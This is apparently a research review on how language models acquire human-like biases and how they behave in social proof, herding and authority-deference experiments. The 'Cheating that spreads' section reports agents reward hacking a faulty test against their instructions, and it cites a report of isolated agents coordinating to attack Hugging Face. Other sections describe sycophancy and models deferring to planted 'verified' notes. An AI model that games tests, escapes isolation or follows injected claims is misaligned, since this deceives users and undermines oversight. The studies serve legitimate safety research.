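The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, we take its average distance *a* from the others in its group and its average distance *b* from the other group, and divide (*b* − *a*) by the larger of *a* and *b*. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 when models are about as far from their own group as from the other. Only the grouping by pretrained base scored significantly better than chance here. In a more detailed comparison that scored each scenario separately, instruction data also had a significant effect, about half as large as that of the pretrained base.

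The directions of two biases support the same conclusion. After its original tuning, OLMo leaned away from the human pattern on the certainty effect and on one form of belief bias, while T5 leaned toward it. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their base, even though they were tuned on the other model's instruction data. The grouping result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

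This is good evidence that pretraining affects which biases a tuned model has, but the effect is modest. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training data, so "pretraining" here covers much more than human text. The experiment also did not include reward training.

The two studies are compatible, since one examines how strongly tuning brings out a bias and the other examines what determines the overall pattern. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves latent biases in the model and that tuning changes how they appear in its answers.

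Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the strongest evidence that the shortcuts come from post-training, reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or worked examples with wrong answers. They then counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong answer it suggested. In four of five model families, the pretrained version made at most 4% as many switches as the tuned version.

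That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a pretrained model that knows fewer answers has fewer right ones to abandon. But they also calculated rates for one model family, OLMo-2. The pretrained model abandoned 5.3% of its right answers, and the instruction-tuned model abandoned 57.7%. This increase came before any training on preferences or rewards, so rewards cannot have caused it.

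Gupta and colleagues also looked for latent forms of these habits in the pretrained models. In each tuned model, they identified a direction in its internal activity that separated cases where it followed a cue from cases where it didn't. The corresponding direction in four of the pretrained models was almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means identical. The pretrained models showed clearer signs of the habit of following a user's suggested answer than of the other habits. For most of these cues, it therefore seems unlikely that tuning merely exposed a habit that was already fully formed.

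The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was the exception. Its pretrained version switched even more often than the tuned one. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues say this may have contributed, but they could not test it. If it did, a model could pick up a habit in pretraining without getting it directly from people.

These experiments used fairly small models that had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Still, they suggest a plausible reason why an agent might trust the word "verified". Instruction tuning teaches a model that whatever the user provides is meant to be used, which is probably true in most of the training examples.

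### Tenits and Tanas

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tried to distinguish imitation from sensible inference in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They ran each study many times, in fresh sessions, on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which are both from 2024 and well behind current models.

In the first study, the researchers told the models that Tenits and Tanas are equally valuable currencies of one country, but that people treat them differently, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a guaranteed payment in one currency. Other sessions reversed the currencies.

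The models favored the currency that people preferred. When the certain payment was 10, equal to what the lottery was worth, 37.5% of sessions accepted it only in the preferred currency. When it was 5, half of what the lottery was worth, 17% still did. Yechiam and Tarabeih acknowledge that this could be a sensible inference, because people may have an unstated reason to prefer one currency. For instance, shops might accept it more readily.

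The second study was designed to rule out that possibility. This time the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who thinks the currencies are equal would choose the larger amount, so these choices reveal no preference for Tenits. The first choice, for example, shows only that people don't value a Tana at more than 12/11 of a Tenit. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o wrote that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

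This is the best evidence here for shallow imitation, but it is flawed because the prompt still stated that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader who trusts that sentence has some reason to think a preference exists, and may take the examples as a clumsy attempt to show which way it goes. The models may have been cooperating with a badly constructed text, so Gigerenzer's objection to the engineer and lawyer puzzle applies here too.

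The third study concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. The people avoided losses in one version and sought gains in the other. The models then decided whether to accept the same bets.

The researchers summarized each session with λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, so they took the midpoint, 1.35. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read about loss-averse people and about 0.93 after it read about gain seekers. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24 and 1.07.

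Whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of copying without statistical reasoning. But 40% of people accepted the bet with a $5 loss in one version and 80% did in the other, a difference easily large enough to detect with 43 participants, so even a careful reader would have responded to both samples. A better reason to doubt that the model is reasoning sensibly is that other people's dislike of losing gives a model little evidence about whether a bet is worth taking.

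In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of three real research reviews before deciding on the bets. The reviews estimated average human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the first, 1.04 after it read the last, and 1.09 when it read nothing. When it read the full papers, its λ ranged from 1.52 to 1.08. Qwen's averages followed the same order but varied much less. The review with the highest estimate describes loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency, yet the models gave their most loss-averse answers after reading it.

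Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models. Their result is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. If that information is just a paper about loss aversion, a model may reasonably interpret a question about a bet as a request to answer as the people in the paper would.

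All four studies also put the human behavior in the prompt. They show that these models readily adopt behavior they have just read about. Something similar could plausibly happen over trillions of words of training, but the studies did not test this. The copying was easy to reduce. When GPT-4o decided on a whole list of bets at once, the reported behavior affected only the bet with equal gains and losses.

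### More human preferences, more rational beliefs

If models simply copied people, we would expect larger and newer models to copy them better and so make more human mistakes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, all taken from experiments that revealed biases in people, and found this pattern for only one of the two kinds of question.

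In one preference question, the model first starts with $1,000 and chooses between gaining $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. It then starts with $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. Larger and newer models answered the preference questions more like people do. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2.

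Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to the belief questions, which test reasoning about probability and evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find statistical truths. They did not test either idea. The result is evidence against the crude view that models simply imitate human text, but the shortcuts could still come from text. Human writing contains both the gambler's fallacy and textbook corrections of it, and a model that predicts text better will learn more of both. Some of the test questions are also decades old, so they may have been in the model's training data.

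This is less reassuring for the museum agent than it may sound, even though a museum's closing time is a matter of belief. Questions of this type usually supply the relevant facts and test the reasoning, while the agent has to decide which page to believe, which is a different skill.

### Shortcuts that need no human prose

Training a network on material with no human behavior in it can test the architecture explanation. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small language models from scratch on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. Some models had to recall the whole list in any order and tended to start from its beginning, as people do. Others had to recall only the last few words and did best on the most recent ones. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks together remembered the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Large language models show a similar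 pattern with long documents.

The preference for the beginning of the list also appeared in an older type of network that processes words in order, but not in T5, which processes the whole list in both directions before producing an answer. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports the same preference in another type of network, in a setup designed to keep out human biases. Training without text can therefore produce a human-like effect that we might have mistaken for imitation of human text.

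Even here, architecture doesn't explain everything. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the advantage of recent words to the task that required them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) similarly found that the usual design gives a network information about position, but that the network makes less use of the middle only if its training examples favor both ends. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that the influence of each position was almost the same whatever the text, with correlations above 0.99. We would expect this if the bias were fixed in the network, whatever its origin, rather than dependent on the content.

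Salvatore and colleagues also cite research showing that human forgetting matches patterns in news articles and emails, where recent items are the most likely to come up again. A model could learn a preference for recent words from these patterns without training on any description of people who have that preference. Text contains information about the world people adapted to as well as about people themselves.

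*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to study human thinking. The researchers asked a language model, Claude 2, to invent thousands of small prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calorie intake, and to fill in the numbers. Where they compared these problems with real data sets, the statistics were similar. For example, only a few cues mattered much in a typical classification problem. They then trained small networks on the invented problems, using the correct answers as targets instead of human guesses.

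The networks, called ERMI, nevertheless behaved like people across 15 experiments. They learned rising straight lines more easily than falling ones and had difficulty with the same types of categories. In choices between two options, networks trained on problems with cues ranked by importance relied mostly on a single cue, much as take-the-best does. Those trained on problems where every cue pointed in a known direction gave all cues nearly equal weight. People do the same in both conditions.

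The researchers supplied part of the structure for these choices themselves by asking Claude for ranked or same-direction cues. A comparison network trained on hand-designed problems learned the same strategies. Still, the networks developed human-like shortcuts without being trained on any human decisions. Jagadish and colleagues found that ERMI predicted people's choices better than language models did directly. A model that shares a shortcut with people may have adapted to the same world, as described in text, rather than copied people.

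### What the evidence settles about origin

The resemblance between models' shortcuts and human ones is well established, though it varies with the model and the task. It is also well established that more than one stage of training influences these shortcuts. Pretraining affects a model's biases in ways that persist when the instruction data changes, and instruction tuning can make a model much more likely to follow misleading cues. At least some position effects can arise without human prose.

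A model could plausibly have learned any particular shortcut from descriptions of people using it, but this has not been established. A direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text without such descriptions, and then tune both the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different bodies of text but rejected the idea as too costly.

The argument about mismatch does not depend on whether models take their shortcuts from human text. A model may instead have learned to use some cues from tuning examples in which nearly everything in the prompt was true and relevant. An agent that learned from such examples to trust its context would be badly prepared for the open web, even if no person had the same habit.

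## Social proof: following what others chose

Social proof means treating others' choices or beliefs as a reason to choose or believe the same thing. An agent's context can include a record of what others did. For example, a shop page shows how many customers bought a kettle, and an agent in a team can open its teammates' files. As the example of the five peers showed, the strength of that reason depends heavily on whether the others decided independently.

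### Three reasons to go along

Suppose an agent is about to report that a museum closes at five, then sees that four other agents have reported six. It could switch to six because the others may know something about the museum, or to fit in with them. It could also switch because it concludes that whoever runs the task accepts "six" regardless of when the museum closes.

In 1955 the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, which is learning from others, from normative influence, which is going along with others to be accepted. People under normative influence conform more when others can see what they do. An agent that infers what is allowed from what others chose is also learning from them, but about the rules of the task rather than about the options.

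A model can clearly follow others to learn from them, because this requires no motive beyond getting the answer right. It can also follow them to infer what is allowed, since developers train models to produce work that people or programs accept. Wanting acceptance applies less clearly, because a model that answers once and keeps no memory of its colleagues gains nothing from their approval. But it may have learned from human writing how people behave when they care about approval, and may behave the same way when its context describes such a situation.

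*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested conformity with a question that has no right answer. Twenty participants in a meeting vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and the opinions of a few peers who preferred the other. With four such peers, four of the six models voted with the peers more often when everyone would see who voted for what than when the ballot was secret. When the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation, conformity rose in five of the six. GPT-5.1's votes changed little when the ballot was no longer secret, but changed a lot when the evaluation was added.

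The peers knew as much about fruit in the secret ballot as in the open one, so the difference can't come from the models learning from them. It doesn't show that the models want acceptance, though. The prompt cast the model as a named person in a meeting, and a model that continues the scene plausibly will behave as such a person would. Giving way to colleagues over a piece of fruit is also polite. For someone who builds a team of agents, why the models conform may matter less than what triggers it. A harness that tells agents their peers will rate them could increase agreement without improving the answers.

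### The Music Lab, with people and with models

In the theory of cascades, each choice becomes evidence for the next person. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this in 2006 with an experiment called Music Lab. Visitors to online markets could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, one "independent world" hid the number of downloads and eight "influence worlds" displayed it. Every world began with zero downloads and ran separately, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. Showing the counts widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

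Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them in training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of them as it liked. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

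For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Most recommended titles first, with counts |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

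The independent world shows what a model's agents recommend when they can't see one another's choices. To measure how far an influence world departed from this, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

D = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

*p* is a song's share of all recommendations in the influence world, *q* is its share in the independent world, and we add up the terms for all the songs. D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds. If there were only two songs, and a 50–50 split in the independent world became 90–10 in an influence world, D would be about 0.37. Under strong influence, D averaged 1.19 across the 13 models.

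All 13 models herded. Their average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio was lower under strong influence probably because sorting the list affected people more than it affected the models. People tend to choose from the top of any list, whereas most of the models chose about evenly from all positions when the order was random.

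The researchers also measured unpredictability, which is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds that started out identical. All the models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, because they were sensitive to whoever went first. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, later agents reproduced the chance choices of earlier ones. Song shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with shares among the 690 who followed, while shares in the influence worlds had a correlation of only 0.118 with those in the independent world.

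Human crowds tended to recover from such accidents. The researchers split each world's history into two halves and compared popularity in each half with the ranking in the independent world. The second half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Under weak influence, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. In the model worlds, the changes went in both directions, and under strong influence they averaged about zero. 720 agents weren't enough for the model worlds to correct themselves, though they might have done so in a longer run.

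A single agent has some reason to follow the count, because it must choose four songs and the only other information it has is their titles. But the count is a flawed cue because an agent can recommend only songs it has opened, so the count depends partly on how many agents opened the song. A song that 200 agents opened and 100 recommended has a higher count than one that 20 opened and 19 recommended, although 95% of the agents that opened the second song recommended it, compared with 50% for the first. Consistent with this, divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75 when the researchers let each agent open 12 songs instead of four.

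Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, diverged less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence.

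These two advantages are hard to separate because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others averaged 11. A few models with similar scores allow a rough comparison. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, scored 19, and DeepSeek-V3.1, run without reasoning, scored 21. Under strong influence, song shares among R1's agents had a correlation of 0.63 with those in the independent world, compared with 0.32 for V3.1. But the correlation was 0.67 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without reasoning and scored 24, and only 0.39 for GPT-5 nano, which reasons and scored 19. Reasoning may help, but something else about these models also matters. The test did not include the strongest current models, and Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to keep falling.

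### How far the comparison with people goes

The figures of nine and four times are less certain than the finding that models herd. People in Music Lab heard songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded what they wanted to keep. The agents read lyrics, always opened four songs and recommended songs to others. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark, and say that ruling out these differences as the explanation would require a matched experiment with people.

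The measure D also poses a problem because it is very sensitive to small values of *q*. A song that rises to 20% adds 0.46 to the sum if it started at 2%, but 0.74 if it started at 0.5%. Even without counts, the agents concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. On the Gini index, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when a single song has everything, the models averaged 0.45 and people 0.19. Many songs therefore had very small shares in the models' independent worlds, so some of the gap between models and people could reflect how alike the agents' tastes were to begin with.

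Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, because it compares influence worlds only with each other. Models without reasoning were a little more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people on average. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. It is therefore safer to say that the models did somewhat worse than people, and weak models much worse, than to say that they did nine times worse.

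The agents in each world were also copies of one model, differing only in their personas. This is realistic for many teams of agents, but a group that mixes models might behave differently.

### Whose answer it is

When a question has a right answer, an agent should care about who its peers are only if their identity is evidence of their accuracy or independence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to logical deduction, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model gave up its own answer for the peers' answer.

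With no group labels, conformity was 13.3%. Other versions of the prompt assigned the model and its peers to groups: arbitrary blue and green teams, AI systems and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. Averaged across these groupings, conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers who answered wrongly belonged to the model's group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other one. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with the person's own group and 8% with the other group.

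The meaningless teams had the largest effect on resistance, with only 4.2% conformity to a wrong majority from the other team. This prevented some errors because the peers were always wrong, but a model that disregards peers because they are labeled green will also disregard them when they are right. Humans were the exception, as conformity to a wrong human majority was 11.8%, which is not significantly different from the result without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human opinions from being discounted this way, or that models already assume unlabeled participants are human.

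The most troubling result for teams of agents is that models followed a wrong majority from their own family in 16.4% of trials, compared with 6.9% for a wrong majority from the GPT family. Copies of a model are likely to share its mistakes, so if the two families are about equally accurate, models should follow a majority from their own family less often than one from the GPT family.

The researchers then added one ally who gave the right answer. In the classic experiments on people by Solomon Asch, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Here the effect depended on which group the ally came from:

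| Wrong majority from | No ally | Ally from model's own group | Ally from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made no real difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group, the ally's correct answer made the model more likely to choose a wrong one.

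Asking the models to think step by step also helped here. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the average effects of the majority's group were no longer significant.

### Wrong peers and right peers

The majority was always wrong in those trials, so they didn't measure what a model loses by ignoring peers who are right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested the effects of both right and wrong peers. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven data sets alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers either all gave the right answer or all gave the same wrong one, except in the mixed condition, where three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

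Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers after seeing mixed answers from peers and 62.9% after seeing only wrong ones, an increase of 47 points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers after seeing mixed answers and 51.5% after seeing only right ones, an increase of 19 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

They caution that the peers gave no explanations, which a model may need to solve a question it has just got wrong, and that the questions models got wrong at first were probably harder. The mixed condition also exaggerates the contrast because it already had three votes for the right answer. Making all the peers right added only three more, while making them all wrong removed those three and added at least five votes for one wrong answer.

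If we leave out the mixed condition and compare only the unanimous groups, the gap shrinks to 62.9% against 51.5%. It also varies by model, and neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Gemma-2-9B relied on its peers selectively. Qwen2.5-7B almost always copied a unanimous group, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored its peers, abandoning 18.4% of its right answers and correcting 5.0% of its wrong ones.

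A small advantage for wrong peers can still matter, because a competent model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. At the average rates, unanimous wrong peers would make it lose 44 right answers (62.9% of 70), while unanimous right peers would fix about 15 wrong ones (51.5% of 30). If the peers are equally reliable on questions the model finds easy and hard, they must be right more than about 74% of the time for the model to gain from seeing their answers. Six independent peers with 70% accuracy would be right far more often than that when they all agreed, but six copies making one shared judgment would still be right only 70% of the time.

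Peers who argue may have a different effect from peers who only vote. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked opinions in 4,400 simulated networks of 18 to 42 agents that exchanged posts for ten rounds. It found that when two persuaders argued opposite sides of a policy question, reading a persuader's own posts reliably predicted how an agent's opinion would move next. Reading the same position from an ordinary agent predicted a smaller movement. With two opposing persuaders, average opinions ended up close to the model's opinion before any discussion, whereas a lone persuader usually pulled them away from it. The links between reading and opinion are associations, and the agents were reading arguments, so this is only weak evidence about copying. It does suggest that a position can spread through agents who were not instructed to promote it.

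### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents also see how their teammates work, including when those teammates break rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

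Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run visible tests on its code. One test had the wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special code for particular test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong value. Exploiting a flaw in the grading like this is called reward hacking.

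Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models showed the same effect to different degrees. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

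Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

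### Did the agents just work out what was rewarded?

Perhaps these agents had correctly inferred what the system rewarded, rather than following their teammates. Much of the evidence supports this. In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nobody to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one accurate sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who had an empty record and didn't see the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

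The labels also affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, though the reason a model gives may not be what caused its choice.

Other results are harder to explain if agents cared only about what was rewarded. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Removing the labels from the record reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. Adding a note that the test was known to be faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, even though the reward was unchanged. Some agents may have taken the test as a sign of what the user wanted until they read the note.

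Vaid's second explanation is that the record supplied a method. Honest code always failed, while the record contained code that passed. When lone agents saw an unattributed working cheat, cheating rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. The agents could also run the tests and see that a "rejected" cheat passed, which gave them some reason to doubt the label. There may also be a small social effect. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt.

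Most likely, the acceptance rule starts much of the cheating and the visible code makes it easy to continue. The agents correctly judged what would be rewarded, but their instructions explicitly prohibited the cheat and gave them an honest alternative. An "accepted" label was a highly reliable cue to what the check would pass but a poor cue to what the user wanted. In most programming work, code that passes the check is also what the user wants, so an agent can get used to treating one as the other. This mistake was avoidable, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same labels and did not make it.

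The effect was also mostly confined to the context window. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. Agents whose first record had been empty did so 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system had approved the cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. In another experiment with unlabeled code and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate objected, and 2 when two did. Dissent was much more effective here than in the trials by Soffer and colleagues, where the ally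 gave only an answer. The tasks and models differed, but one plausible reason is that these warnings explained what was wrong, so the other agents could check it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another used a shared message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. This mainly shows coordination, since the agents shared tools and assigned one another work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they copied one another.

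## Authority: deferring to whoever is said to know

Authority deference means accepting a claim because of who or what is said to be behind it. The museum agent did this when it gave up a correct closing time for one that a web page called "verified". A single note can be as persuasive as five matching answers because of the name on it.

### Belief and action, sources and users

An expert's claim is a reason to believe it, which gives experts authority over belief. Principals, the people an agent works for, have authority over action because their requests are reasons to act. An agent can rely on a museum's website for opening hours, but the instruction to buy a ticket has to come from the user, who may be wrong about the hours.

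Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority when messages conflict. Kumar and Chopra point out that this training doesn't establish whether a factual statement in a tool's output is correct.

A language model can defer to an outside source or to the user about what is true, and training that reduces sycophancy may not change how much the model defers to sources.

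Some of that deference is useful. The museum may have changed its hours since the model's training ended, and an agent has no way to check everything it reads. Developers add search tools precisely so that the results can overrule the model. Suppose there are two possible closing times, the agent's own answer is right with probability *p*, a source is right with probability *v*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds in favor of the source are

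*v*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *v*)

Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 95% of the time disagrees. The odds are 0.19 to 0.04 in the source's favor, so the source has an 83% chance of being right. The agent should defer whenever the source's reliability, *v*, is greater than the agent's confidence, *p*. It therefore needs a more reliable source before deferring on subjects it knows well than on subjects it doesn't.

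### What "verified" does to a right answer

Kumar and Chopra used two-choice trivia questions to test how readily models defer to a source described as reliable. Each question came in three versions. The neutral version had only the question and the options. The correct-source version began with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is Uranus", and the wrong-source version began with the same note but gave the wrong answer. The model replied in a sentence of its own. The main measure was the flip rate, which is the share of a model's correct neutral answers that became wrong in the wrong-source version.

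| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Flip rate after a wrong "verified" note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never did, so this deference isn't inevitable in a language model.

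Grok and OLMo-3.1 have similar flip rates, but Grok has more to lose by deferring. OLMo-3.1 did no better than a coin toss without the note, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses. Grok was right about 91% of the time without a note and 11% of the time after a wrong one. Even if a correct note always led it to the right answer, Grok would benefit from such notes only if at least 89% of them were correct. For OLMo-3.1, the same calculation gives 41%.

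Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note while keeping the wrong answer fixed. In all five open-weight models, a hedged note ("One source suggests the answer might be...") caused the fewest flips and the "verified" note caused the most. Gemma-4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time after the hedged note and 21% after a note beginning "It is strongly suggested", but 66% or 67% after notes that cited a verified source. A claim of verification therefore raised Gemma-4's error rate much more than a confident tone did.

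A careful reader would also give more weight to "verified" than to "one source suggests". But either phrase is as easy to type as a made-up statistic, and nothing in these results suggests that the models would give "verified" less weight if it became a less reliable sign that a claim is true.

The notes also appeared in the prompt with no indication of their source, so a model could reasonably treat one as an answer key the user wanted it to use. In a later test, the researchers put the same claim inside a block marked as a retrieved document, which is closer to what a search agent receives. The rate of wrong answers fell from 85% to 41% for Qwen3.5, from 98% to 70% for GPT-OSS, from 89% to 57% for OLMo-2 and from 83% to 64% for OLMo-3.1. The effect is still large, but the earlier figures probably overstate what a web page could do. None of the tests involved a live search or tracked what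 an agent did with its wrong answer.

### The same claim from a user

Kumar and Chopra also presented the same wrong answers as a user's claim, in the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is...". This had less effect on most of the models than the verified source did. The verified source raised Grok's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by less than one. For GPT-5.4, the source raised the rate by 35 points and the user's claim lowered it by 3. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and neither had an effect on Gemini.

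Some of the gap comes from the wording, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified" and the user's claim came after the question instead of before it. In another set of prompts, the researchers quoted the same claim each time and changed only the line naming the speaker. The gap between source and user in GPT-OSS shrank from 87 points to 50, even though the user no longer claimed any expertise. Laying the prompt out as labeled fields reduced it to 39, so the speaker's identity clearly matters, but less than the first comparison suggests.

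### Removing a direction

Kumar and Chopra intervened in the models' internal activity to investigate whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user depend on the same thing inside the model, because the models' behavior alone can't show this.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. We can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found a direction in this space for deference to sources as follows:

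1. They averaged the activations for questions with no note.
2. They averaged the activations for the same questions with a wrong answer from a verified source.
3. They subtracted the first average from the second, which gives an arrow from one point to the other.

They found a user direction in the same way, from prompts in which the user gave the wrong answer.

Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of an activation lies along it. If *h* is the activation and *v* is the arrow scaled to a length of one, the new activation is

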